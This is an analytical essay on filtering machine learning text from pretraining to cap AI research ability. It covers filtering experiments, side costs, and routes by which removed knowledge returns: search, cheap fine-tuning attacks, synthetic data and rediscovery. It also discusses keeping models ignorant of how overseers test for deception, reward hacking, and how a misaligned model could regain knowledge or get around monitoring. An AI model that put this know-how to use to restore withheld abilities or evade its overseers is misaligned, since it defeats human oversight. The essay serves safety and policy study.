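An ability survives filtering to the extent that it follows from general principles the model can learn from the remaining text. Much of machine learning rests on calculus, probability and programming, which a cut at tier 3 would leave in the corpus. A model trained without any machine learning text might be able to derive a standard training method when asked how to reduce an error step by step, even if it didn't know the method's name. None of the five studies tested this kind of reconstruction. Their models were too small to derive much, so the low scores don't show whether a more capable model could reconstruct what was filtered out.

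Machine learning is also harder to separate from neighboring subjects than the topics filtered in these experiments. Medicine and biology overlap, but a developer can remove most of medicine and keep a useful body of biology. Roland and colleagues warn that when a target overlaps heavily with abilities the developer wants to keep, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Machine learning overlaps with mathematics and programming, which are among the abilities that developers most want to improve.

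### The gap to frontier models

Even the unfiltered models were weak by current standards. The one O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 45% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% and leading models score around 90%. They chose 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens partly because of cost, and did all their pretraining runs under a compute contract worth $476,000.

Filtering looks more decisive when the model is weak to begin with, because a small loss can bring a score that is a few points above chance down to chance. In the medical experiment, a 30-fold slowdown left a 1.8-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, which can hardly answer medical questions. But with the same slowdown, a frontier model would know about as much machine learning as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, which could still be a capable research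 assistant. If frontier training compute grew fourfold a year, a 30-fold difference would equal about two and a half years of growth.

The slowdown might also be much larger in a frontier model, since it grew with model size in every experiment that measured it. A 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to more than six years of the same growth. But that figure comes from medicine, which a model can learn little about from other text. If most of machine learning can be learned from mathematics and ordinary code, b would be close to a in the formula above, and the slowdown would barely grow as models got larger.

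## What removing machine learning text would cost other abilities

Deleting machine learning text leaves a developer with less text to train on. The developer can replace the missing tokens with other text, but the model still won't be able to help the many people who use machine learning for harmless purposes, such as a biologist who needs to adapt a neural network. Deletion may also weaken abilities that draw on the same material, such as statistics and programming.

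### Lost training data

The reduction in corpus size is the least important effect of filtering. By the earlier estimates, tiers 1 to 3 make up roughly 0.1% to 1.2% of a combined web and code corpus, and a filter with a 1% false positive rate would remove about another 1% by mistake.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested removing much more text in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They took a collection of educational web pages, removed every page from sites that now disallow AI companies' crawlers, which was 8% of the tokens, and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. The resulting model averaged 42.8% on ten general tests, against 42.5% for a model trained on everything. Its small lead came from one test, and it was about 0.3 points behind on the other nine. Also removing 1,158 news sites took out roughly another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6%.

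Fan and colleagues think the news sites mattered so little because other sites republish their articles or report the same facts. If people copy machine learning knowledge as widely, deleting a few sources would reduce general ability only slightly, mainly because it would remove little knowledge. A filter that targets a subject also removes the copies, so it could do more harm than this experiment suggests. Blocking the sites also hurt some specialised abilities. The model trained without them was worse at questions based on tables and lists, and adding the blocked medical pages back late in training noticeably improved medical knowledge.

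Machine learning papers are also denser than most web text. *Intern-S1* (2025), which describes a model built for scientific work, reports that scientific PDFs contain a lot of knowledge that rarely appears on web pages. The model's developers used more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data in one stage of training. They gave special processing to six fields (mathematics, physics, chemistry, and the life, earth and materials sciences), which did not include machine learning. Even by the high estimate, arXiv's machine learning papers would amount to only about 1% of that scientific data, so developers can find plenty of dense text elsewhere.

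### A filter that removed a tenth of the corpus

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, is the closest direct test of removing text about AI. It examines whether models misbehave partly because they are trained on so much text about misbehaving AI, by comparing 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with and without such text.

Their blocklist has 685 terms in nine categories. Any one of 221 of these terms was enough to remove a document. Those 221 were the names of fictional machines such as Skynet, AI safety organisations, AI companies, and general AI terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". The other terms removed a document only in combination, when a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", appeared with a word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

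Tice and colleagues meant to keep basic knowledge about AI, but they put recall ahead of precision. They wanted their filter to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of text about AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. The filter also removed a lot of other text. Its most frequent triggers were mostly technical terms, including "machine learning" and "neural networks". It removed a podcast transcript that was largely an advertisement for a course on professional networking, and it would have removed the maintenance manual for electrical transformers mentioned earlier.

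The blocklist removed 9.30% of their 500-billion-token pretraining corpus, so Tice and colleagues repeated about 46 billion tokens of the remaining text to replace it. They then trained both models in the same way to act as assistants and gave them seven tests.

| Test | Ability | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 53% | 53% |
| ARC Easy | School science | 85% | 83% |
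| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 35% | 35% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 66% | 65% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 11% | 10% |
| CUTE | Spelling and letters within words | 33% | 28% |
| Average | | 49% | 48% |

The one-point drop in the main comparison is probably noise. Half of it comes from the spelling test, and it is hard to see why text about AI would help with spelling. Tice and colleagues trained three more pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI at different stages, and in all three pairs the filtered model had the higher average, by 0.3 to 2 points. School mathematics is a possible exception, since the filtered models tied with the unfiltered ones in two of the four pairs and scored 3 and 6 points lower in the other two.

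This is good evidence that a developer can remove a tenth of a web corpus, including much of its writing about AI, without much harm to general knowledge. It is weak evidence about the effect of removing technical papers and code. The pretraining corpus was general web text, with no collections from arXiv or GitHub for the filter to remove, and none of the seven tests covers programming, statistics or data analysis. About 15% of the conversations used to turn the models into assistants were about coding, which could have hidden a gap even if the tests had covered programming. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so someone could run programming and statistics tests on them without training anything new. But the models solve only a third of school mathematics problems, so they might be too weak to show a loss in harder work.

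Tice and colleagues concluded that filtering was not worth its complexity and the risk of losing useful text. Filtering reduced the rate at which models chose a misaligned action from 45% to 31%, while adding stories of well-behaved AI to the unfiltered corpus reduced it to 9%. That conclusion doesn't carry over to a research cap, because adding text can't stop a model from learning how to train a neural network.

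### What code and mathematics contribute

Millidge's second objection was that machine learning papers might improve reasoning in general, as code seems to. The best recent test of the claim about code is by Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and trained models with and without its code, then with and without its mathematics. Each time, they filled the gap with more of everything else. The experiment therefore measures a trade:

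net cost = tokens removed × (value of a removed token − value of its replacement)

Removing code from the pretraining data can improve other abilities. It made the models much worse at programming but better at mathematics. The models trained with code scored 14% lower on mathematics, on average, than those trained without it. The difference was largest on hard problems. The models trained with code scored 47% lower on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but did about equally well on the easier GSM8K.

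Earlier studies found that code helps reasoning, but Zhao and colleagues think those studies defined code too broadly. Their own category held only programs, with the comments and explanations stripped out. They kept notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other mixtures of code and prose in every run, and they credit such mixtures with much of the benefit reported earlier. This explanation is an inference, because they never tested removing the mixtures.

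They did test a related idea within mathematics, replacing some of the text with longer texts that had explicit reasoning steps while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Mathematics scores rose by 18% on average and programming scores fell by about 1%, though the models got slightly worse at easy problems.

If Zhao and colleagues are right, a bare training script contributes little to general reasoning, and less than a tutorial that explains it. A filter that stops at tier 2 removes most of the scripts but leaves most of the tutorials, while one that extends to tier 3 removes both. A developer can replace the lost tutorials with more tutorials on physics or economics, which can also mix code with explanation.

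Removing machine learning code would also change the overall share of code very little. If code is 20% of a corpus and machine learning is 2% of the code, removing it lowers the code share to 19.6%. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and put the best code share for reasoning in ordinary language at 15% to 25%. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared shares of 25%, 35% and 45% and found mixed effects: more code helped on some science and social questions and hurt on physical ones. Three mixtures are too few to establish much, and the paper cautions that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Still, if changes of 10 or 20 points have mixed effects, a change of 0.4 points is unlikely to have a noticeable one.

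Losing mathematics text is more of a worry. Including it raised the scores of Zhao and colleagues' models by 37% on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and by 11% on another such test, but lowered them by 17% on a test of reasoning about what a program does. A cut at tier 4 removes only part of mathematics, but that part includes optimisation, linear algebra and probability, which are probably among the more useful areas for programmers. Such a cut could weaken the model at difficult programming that has nothing to do with AI.

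### Statistics, data analysis and numerical programming

Rathi and Radford's medical filter only slightly harmed ability in biology, probably because biology has a large literature that doesn't mention medicine. A cut at tier 2 should likewise do little harm to statistics, because medicine, psychology and economics all teach regression and significance testing. A cut at tier 3 would remove many explanations of cross-validation (checking a fitted model on data held back from it), which people now learn largely from machine learning courses.

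How much the filter harms data analysis ability depends on how it treats mixed documents. A notebook that cleans a table of hospital records and then fits a neural network is mostly ordinary analysis, and deleting the whole notebook removes that analysis along with the machine learning code. Deleting whole projects would remove even more ordinary analysis.

Numerical programming would suffer sooner, since PyTorch is in tier 2. The physicist in the earlier example used PyTorch to fit the conductivity of a metal bar. A model trained without the library's code and documentation could still explain how heat moves through the bar, but it would be poor at helping with the program.

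The compute penalties that Shilov and colleagues measured after removing biology from Wikipedia give a rough scale for these losses. A penalty converts to a slowdown:

slowdown = 1 ÷ (1 − penalty)

The slowdown factor for the sciences next to biology was about 1.08 when the filter removed only biology, and 3 when it removed those sciences too. Cutting at tier 2 or 3 is like removing only biology, and cutting at tier 4 is like removing the neighbouring sciences as well. The figures below are guesses based on that comparison.

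| Cut-off | General knowledge and prose | Statistics and data analysis | Numerical programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No visible loss | No visible loss | Under 1.1 |
| Tier 2 | No visible loss | Under 1.1 | About 1.1, and more where programs use PyTorch |
| Tier 3 | No visible loss | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Tier 4 | Some loss in reasoning | 3 or more | 3 or more |

If training compute grows fourfold a year, as in the earlier example, a slowdown of 1.1 sets the model back by less than a month in that area. A slowdown of 1.5 sets it back about three and a half months, and a slowdown of 3 sets it back nine or ten. Most developers could probably accept the slowdowns in the first three rows, but the fourth would be hard to justify for a general-purpose model.

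These guesses assume an accurate filter. By the earlier calculation, a false positive rate of 1% could remove all of the supporting mathematics, so a developer who aims for tier 3 with a poor classifier may end up with the losses in the tier 4 row.

### Engineers and scientists who would lose help

A model that keeps all its related abilities can still be useless to someone who wants help with machine learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that limiting what a model can do may conflict with a company's commercial aims. It gives the example of coding, which is useful for both ordinary work and cyberattacks.

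Demand for tier 1 seems small, since Anthropic expected its limits on such help to affect about 0.03% of traffic. But the help may be worth more than that share suggests, because one request can come from a team about to spend millions on a training run.

Many more people do tier 3 work, such as forecasting a shop's sales or training a first image classifier for a class. A cut at tier 2 would leave the model with the standard methods for this work, so it could still write the program. But it might fail to fix a network that won't train, because the explanation is often in the research literature or the library's source code.

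The same difficulty arises in applied science. A cut at tier 3 would remove many papers that apply machine learning to other sciences, along with their findings about proteins or galaxies. Filtering tokens or passages could keep more of the science. But the model would still struggle to tell a biologist whether to trust a neural network's prediction, which matters more as more laboratories use such predictions.

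### The dispute over alignment research

Some of the people most interested in a filter also want AI models to help with alignment research. To allow this, Millidge proposed screening the filtered model for safety and then specialising it for this work. Millidge would still withhold some material from the specialised model, such as the exact protocols for testing whether a model is deceptive.

Recent evidence suggests that specialising a model later would take little data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld the training signal for single skills, such as responding to check in chess, and later restored it. Their most advanced chess models then needed only 3.1% to 7.5% as much data as a new model to reach the same level, even counting the steps to restart training. A model with 7 billion parameters recovered a withheld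 programming language in much the same way. Alignment research is far broader than a rule of chess, though, and Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that learning a subject after pretraining may work less well than learning it during pretraining.

The larger difficulty is that Millidge's answer addresses a different problem. Millidge worried that a model might use its knowledge to deceive its overseers, so a model that passes the screening can reasonably be taught more. With a research cap, the concern is the ability itself, even in a model that passes. Much of alignment research is training models, running experiments on them and studying their internal computations, and an assistant that is good at this will probably be good at improving models too. A removable module for trusted users would not help, since those users include the researchers the cap is meant to slow.

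Tice and colleagues are wary of filtering for another reason. In an online discussion of their results, one of them said the team did not expect to recommend removing talk of AI from pretraining data, because it was concerned that models would become much worse at thinking about AI. Such models would be less useful for automated alignment research and would give policymakers and the public worse advice about the risks of superintelligence.

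Another participant argued that a filtered model might also behave worse in some situations. One example is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers grade it. A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often. But if it discovers an exploit by chance, it has less reason to see it as a mistake, and training may teach it to cheat more generally. Tice and colleagues' personality tests slightly support the idea that a filtered model lacks some relevant knowledge. When asked to answer as an AI system, their filtered model gave answers closer to random, which they interpreted as a poor grasp of how such a system should behave. They still see a case for removing some narrow material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning.

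A research cap could avoid part of this loss by keeping tier 5, the news, policy and general discussion of AI. The model could then explain why people worry about superintelligence and what governments have proposed. It would be less able to judge technical claims, such as whether an experiment shows that a model was hiding its goals. Exempting alignment papers from the filter would help, but many of them also describe how to train better models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as alignment research, and companies now use it to help make their products useful.

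## How a filtered model can regain the missing knowledge

A filter deletes papers and code from a training corpus, but the originals stay on the web. A filtered model can look them up, and anyone who has its weights can train it on them. The model may also learn the same material from training data that the filter never checked, or rediscover it by running experiments.

### Looking it up

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use risky biology information supplied in the prompt. They had a Claude model write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 paper abstracts. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, as did the unfiltered one.

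This test is easy because the model only has to find an answer in a short passage. A researcher has to decide which papers to read, combine them and notice when one doesn't apply. But a capable model can do much of this without knowing the field's vocabulary. If a training run becomes unstable, a model that has never seen the term "gradient clipping" can search for the symptoms and find the forum thread that the filter removed from its training data. A model that can read a million tokens at once could take in 50 to 100 papers of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens each before starting work.

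A filtered model that looks up missing knowledge has to do so again in every session unless it keeps notes, and it is unlikely to search for an idea it has no reason to think exists. No published experiment seems to measure how much research ability a filtered model regains by reading.

Circuit breaking, the retraining method that scrambles a model's response to harmful text, was a partial defence. Filtered models that had also gone through it resisted answering even when given the abstract. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues first trained a model on the risky papers and then supplied the abstract. A version of circuit breaking for machine learning would also have to scramble the model's response to a training loop without affecting its response to other Python code.

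In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues thought that a search tool would make a model little more useful to an attacker, who could use the same tool directly. By autumn 2026, O'Brien, who led the work, considered this a failure of foresight. O'Brien can already program but still gets a great deal of help from Claude agents that automate experiments around the clock. The same applies to a research cap, because a laboratory's staff know the literature and want the model for its labour. They lose little if it has to read the papers first.

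### Training on the removed text

Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on the text that the filter removed. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of training needed to restore the ability. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the risky biology papers for 10,000 steps, a total of 305 million tokens over two passes through the collection. The filtered models resisted all but one of the tampering attacks better than the alternatives did.

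Published accounts disagree about how far the models had recovered after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps and costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues write that their models withstood an attack of that length, and O'Brien's own summary puts the fine-tuned models "well below the no-filtering baseline". The original account should settle the disagreement, because the researchers stopped at 10,000 steps without reaching full recovery. The figure is therefore a lower limit on the training required, although Maiwald and colleagues treat it as an upper limit.

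Their dollar figure is still about right as the price of the attack. By the earlier rule for training compute, the fine-tuning took:

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 10 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, or roughly $40 at the efficiency and rental price Maiwald and colleagues assume.

In their own experiment, they measured full recovery by fine-tuning filtered protein models on the missing viral proteins until the models predicted viral sequences as well as unfiltered ones. In the table, an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations, and the last column compares the recovery compute with an estimate of pretraining compute.

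| Parameters | Compute to recover | Approximate cost | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |

Larger models lose more from filtering, so they have more to regain. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the share of pretraining needed for recovery grows with model size, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for text models. The share clearly rises between the first two rows, but the range for the largest model is too wide to show whether it keeps rising.

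These shares may explain why the biothreat models had not fully recovered. Their 305 million tokens were only 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. If the biothreat models needed the same share as the largest protein model, full recovery would take 1.4 billion to 2.3 billion tokens and cost roughly $200 to $300. Proteins and English text are very different, so this is only a rough guide. By the same rule, restoring a model whose pretraining cost $100 million would cost $250,000 to $420,000, which most individuals could not afford but a company easily could.

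None of these costs includes the data. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text could become the main obstacle for an attacker, because the biothreat papers and accompanying test questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble. This obstacle hardly exists for machine learning. The 305 million training tokens came from two passes over about 150 million distinct tokens. By the earlier estimate, arXiv's machine learning papers held at least 12 times that many in 2022, and anyone can download them sorted by category.

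Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also restore some ability. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its mutation score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a second set of viral tests, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and still scored higher.

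O'Brien and colleagues saw no such effect when they fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, while the same training quickly undid circuit breaking. The effect may depend on how closely the new training data resembles the missing subject. If so, a company that adapts a filtered model to its own statistical software could unintentionally restore part of the model's machine learning ability.

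### Training data the filter never checks

Besides pretraining corpora, developers train modern models on synthetic text, which other models write, and on tasks and conversations in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. If an unfiltered model writes the synthetic text, it can reintroduce knowledge that the filter removed. For instance, it might use a neural network to illustrate a lesson on probability. Running the classifier on synthetic text would catch the obvious cases, but would probably miss practical advice that an unfiltered model gives in ordinary words.

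Models trained only on old text illustrate the problem, because their developers also try to keep out a large body of knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Its developers used a classifier to find text that was too modern, but the model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Modern text can get in because some old books have modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents are misdated.

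Post-training brought in more modern influence. Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made instruction data and built their own from sources such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks. But they also used one Claude model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold synthetic conversations with it. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles after this process. This is evidence that a model can pick up style from a grader. It is weaker evidence that a model can pick up technical facts this way, although a grader that scores one training method higher than another could pass on facts too.

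Post-training tasks can teach a whole skill that pretraining left out. The developer of *talkie-1930-coder* fine-tuned the old-text model on 100,000 records of a coding agent working through software tasks. The model could write only very simple Python before this training, but afterwards it solved an average of 20 out of 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real issues in open-source software. That score of 4.48% is poor, but the model's pretraining text predates digital computers. A filtered model would already know how to program, so a much smaller set of machine learning tasks might be enough to teach it the missing knowledge.

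Such tasks could easily get into post-training data by accident. If a developer drew 100,000 coding tasks from GitHub at random, then by the earlier estimate 700 to 4,100 would come from AI repositories. The true number could be higher, because developers tend to choose popular Python projects. The filter should therefore run on every post-training set, including the instructions and test code that come with each task.

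A laboratory's own files are harder to deal with. They include the code that trains its models, records of failed runs, design documents and discussions among staff. A filter on public corpora doesn't cover them, and much of their content belongs in tier 1, the methods for training large models. They may also be more useful than the public literature, since companies don't publish everything they learn.

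A company could filter its training code out of the pretraining corpus and still expose the model to it later by using the model as a coding agent. An agent that fixes bugs in the training code has to read it, and will find the model design, the learning rate and perhaps a comment on why an earlier setting failed. To prevent this, the company would have to keep its agents away from its most valuable code, where it most wants their help.

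### Rediscovering methods by experiment

Machine learning is unusually easy to learn by trial and error, because a program can train a small neural network and measure its error in minutes, while a biologist may wait weeks for a laboratory result. A model that can do calculus and write code might work out a basic training method, then try variations and keep the ones with the lowest error.

Research agents already work in much this way. *EurekAgent* (2026) describes several machine learning systems that improve their code over many rounds, guided by scores on data held back from training. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) cites an older precedent that used no language model, *AutoML-Zero* by Real and colleagues (2020). AutoML-Zero started with empty programs and basic mathematical operations, made random changes and kept the programs that learned best. The search found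 small neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight affects the error.

How much of the field a model could rediscover depends on the cost of each trial:

cost of rediscovery = number of trials × cost per trial

Running 1,000 experiments costs $2,000 on small networks at $2 a trial, but $1 billion on a large cluster at $1 million a trial. A filter should therefore be better at withholding knowledge about large training runs, some of which appears only at scale, than knowledge of basic methods. Rediscovery also uses chips that the laboratory needs for new experiments. Cotra estimates that experiment compute matters as much as labour, so even a model that could rediscover everything would slow its developer down for a time.

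Having to rediscover a method may delay a filtered model only once if the model can leave notes for every later copy. The agent in *Epi* (2026), for example, keeps its code, results and the reasons for its decisions from one session to the next, and links each lesson to the experiments that support it. The developer of a filtered model with such a memory would have to delete or filter these notes to stop later copies from regaining the knowledge.

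*Epi* also reports 120 results in mathematics, 100 improved constructions and 20 numerical bounds, that beat the previous records, so the agent can't simply have remembered them. This is fairly good evidence that an agent can find new methods when a program can check its answers. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because nobody had removed the relevant mathematics from the agent's training data, and an agent that knows a field's standard techniques has a much better idea of what to try next.

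The old-text models provide a more direct test because they lack the later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompting a current model to behave as if it lived in the past does not reliably remove what it knows. Such tests therefore need a model trained from scratch. Levine and colleagues showed their model a few Python functions and gave it 100 attempts at each of a set of short programming problems. The old-text model solved far fewer than a model of the same design trained on web text. Each of its correct answers was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In its best-known success, it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

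Scores on this test rose slowly but steadily with training compute. Poor transcription of old documents also held the models back. In separate experiments, training on old text transcribed by conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on text transcribed by people, or 70% after simple cleaning. A model without machine learning text would start from a far better position, because it would have modern mathematics and programming and would need to rediscover one field instead of everything since 1930. The weak results for old-text models therefore don't show that a strong filtered model would fail.

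Success would also need careful checking, since a model might have learned the answer from text that got past the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which presents TypewriterLM, tests for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on old text generally kept to their cutoff dates, but the paper warns that this can't rule out leakage, because a weak model may fail to recall an event even when its training data described it. Similarly, a filtered model that can't answer a question about gradient clipping may still have learned enough from text the filter missed to reinvent it.

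A reader of the biothreat results raised the broader objection that a capable model could reconstruct the missing knowledge from first principles, and that stopping it would require weakening the general reasoning that makes it useful. The objection is stronger for machine learning than for biology, because the model can test its guesses on a computer.

### The Greenblatt and O'Brien exchange

In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Kyle O'Brien discussed online how much these ways of regaining knowledge weaken the case for filtering. Greenblatt began by relaying Jerry Wei's explanation of why Anthropic, where Wei works on safeguards, had decided not to rely on filtering to prevent the misuse of chemistry and biology.

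Wei gave three reasons. First, removing only text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Second, removing more would probably mean deleting a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. Third, models increasingly use tools to do their own research, so what they remember matters less. Anthropic preferred classifiers that monitor a model's conversations and block dangerous ones, partly because the company can update them when someone finds a way around them. Wei did not rule out filtering for other purposes, such as keeping papers on AI control (methods for safely using models that might be untrustworthy) out of training data.

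O'Brien welcomed the account but wanted more evidence. Wei had not said how carefully the data was filtered, how much related knowledge the model lost, or whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked what had replaced the deleted documents. In the biothreat experiments, adding extra general biology material had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

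O'Brien also argued that the answer depends on who might misuse the model. A company can monitor conversations with a model it hosts, but nobody can do this for a model that people download, so keeping the knowledge out of the weights matters much more for downloadable models. For a hosted model, O'Brien suggested making two versions from the base model after midtraining. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, and registered specialists would get a version that the company had trained further on the removed text.

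Another participant argued that even after perfect filtering, the model could find the missing knowledge with a search tool. Stopping it would require training the model not to look or monitoring what it reads, and a developer who could do either reliably wouldn't need the filter.

Defences against misuse, such as monitoring, fail some of the time, and a filter can make them more effective. A single short question may be enough to get a useful answer about a large training run from an unfiltered model. If the model was filtered, the user may have to paste in several papers first, which gives a monitor far more evidence to detect.

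O'Brien has since become more doubtful, writing in autumn 2026 that filtering alone is not enough for downloadable models because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien also worried that the biothreat paper had been too optimistic. Wei's points about broad deletion and tool use seem stronger for machine learning than for biology, because machine learning overlaps more with subjects the developer wants to keep and its literature is free to read.

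### Access for trusted users

Developers sometimes want the knowledge to be recoverable. A company might withhold virology from the public but offer it to vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a hosted model consult a restricted database only when a trusted user is asking. This works less well for machine learning, because other users can find much of the same material on the web.

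Training a separate filtered model for each group of users would be more secure but expensive. Splitting one base model, as O'Brien proposed, saves most of the pretraining but still leaves the company running several models, some of which few people use. Roland and colleagues designed their modular method to avoid both costs. Each layer of the network has a large shared part and a small module for each restricted subject. With one subject, the layer computes:

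output = shared part + m × module

Here m is 1 for users with access and 0 for everyone else. Each module in the 800-million-parameter models had about 49 million parameters.

When the training text is about virology, the algorithm always updates the virology module but updates the shared part only half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge should then end up in the module. On ordinary text, the algorithm switches on a random module in about one batch in five, so that the shared part learns to work with or without the modules. One training run can produce a version of the model for every combination of subjects, whereas filtering needed five runs to produce the five versions in the main comparison.

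The modular models' results came close to those of separate filtered models. In the children's story experiment, the modular models had a compute ratio of 0.95 on the topics they were meant to retain, compared with 0.96 for filtering. With a module removed, the model also resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one. But that test used only about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data could recover some of the ability, as with filtering.

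A company could give the machine learning module to university researchers or its own safety team but not to the public. However, someone who steals the complete weights also gets the module, a risk that filtering does not create.

### When recovery defeats the purpose

How much any of this matters depends on whom the filter is meant to hold back.

| Who might restore the knowledge | Easiest route | What the filter still does |
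|---|---|---|
| A user of a hosted model | Pasting in papers or letting the model search | Makes the attempt longer and easier to notice |
| Someone who downloads the weights | Fine-tuning on arXiv papers | Adds a cost, from hundreds of dollars for a small model to perhaps hundreds of thousands for a large one |
| The developer's own staff | Internal code or an unfiltered version | Very little, unless the company restricts itself |
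| A misaligned model | Searching or experimenting, if it has the tools | Keeps it less informed when it works without them |

A filter is most useful when the developer controls the other ways a model can regain the missing knowledge. With a hosted model, the developer can refuse to fine-tune on machine learning papers, block searches of arXiv, and run the text classifier on what users paste in. Some people will get around these controls, but the developer may only want to slow down most outside users.

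Developers have no control over a model after they release its weights for download. The cost of restoring the missing knowledge might deter a student, but it is small for anyone who can afford serious AI research. One group can also restore the knowledge and share the resulting model, so that others don't have to pay to do the same.

Regained knowledge is less of a problem for Millidge's original aim of keeping a model from learning how its overseers test it, because the overseers can withhold search tools during a test and leave their methods out of the prompts. A participant in the exchange over Wei's explanation similarly pointed out that a model's ability to get around monitoring depends on what it can do without outside help.

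A research cap is hardest to maintain when it applies to the developer itself. Its staff have the weights, the deleted text, the chips and a commercial reason to use them, so they can use any of the routes to restore the missing knowledge within days. To keep the cap in place, the company would have to commit to leaving the deleted text out of later training, limit what its AI agents can read, and let outsiders check that it does both. It would also have to deny those agents access to its own training code.

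## Testing whether a filtered model has lost research ability

The easiest way to test a filtered model is to quiz it on machine learning. A lower score indicates that the model recalls fewer facts, but it may still be able to improve a training run by working out a method or reading about one, and a model with a perfect score may be very bad at choosing the next experiment. Quiz scores can also misrepresent how many facts a model knows.

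### The trouble with WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a biology quiz. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this quiz. When they showed three language models only the four options, without the question, the models got 50% to 55% right.

The stricter subset described earlier leaves out the 405 questions that all three models answered this way. Those questions made the filter look more effective than it was. The blocklist lowered the score by 12.9 points on the full quiz, from 52.8% to 39.9%, but by only 8.5 points on the remaining 868 questions. The 405 questions, just under a third of the quiz, accounted for more than half of the fall. For the version with hidden options, O'Brien and colleagues also excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with the answer "Both A and C".

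A machine learning quiz needs the same checks, but even a well-made one mostly tests recall. A filtered model that doesn't know the term "gradient clipping" might still suggest limiting the size of each update when someone describes an unstable training run. The model would lose points on the quiz even though it kept the knowledge that matters for research.

### Tests of research work

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model. An agent normally gets the data and 24 hours on a machine with one GPU. A program scores the agent's predictions and compares the score with the human leaderboard. In competitions with at least 1,000 teams, a place in the top 10% earns a bronze medal. The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal.

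When the benchmark came out in 2024, the best agent won medals in 16.9% of competitions. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) reached 70.7% in the standard 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. An entry on OpenAI's leaderboard has 77.8%, but it is flagged for using leaked test answers. Most of these competitions involve applying known methods to images, text or tables, which is tier 3 work, so a cut at tier 1 might not change the score at all.

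PaperBench is closer to tiers 1 and 2. An agent receives one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and has to reproduce its results without the original code. According to *RECLAIM* (2026), graders use detailed rubrics that the benchmark's creators developed with the papers' authors. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports an average score of 33.7 out of 100, and *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) later reported 29.9 at a cost of $7.91 per paper. Because each paper explains the method that the filter removed, a good score from a filtered model would show that it can use machine learning text, but would be little evidence of what it remembers.

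RE-Bench has seven automatically scored research-engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under time limits. Recent scores are hard to find, but the time limits make it useful for testing a filter. A filtered model might reach the same result as an unfiltered one but take longer, which a test that records only the final score would not show.

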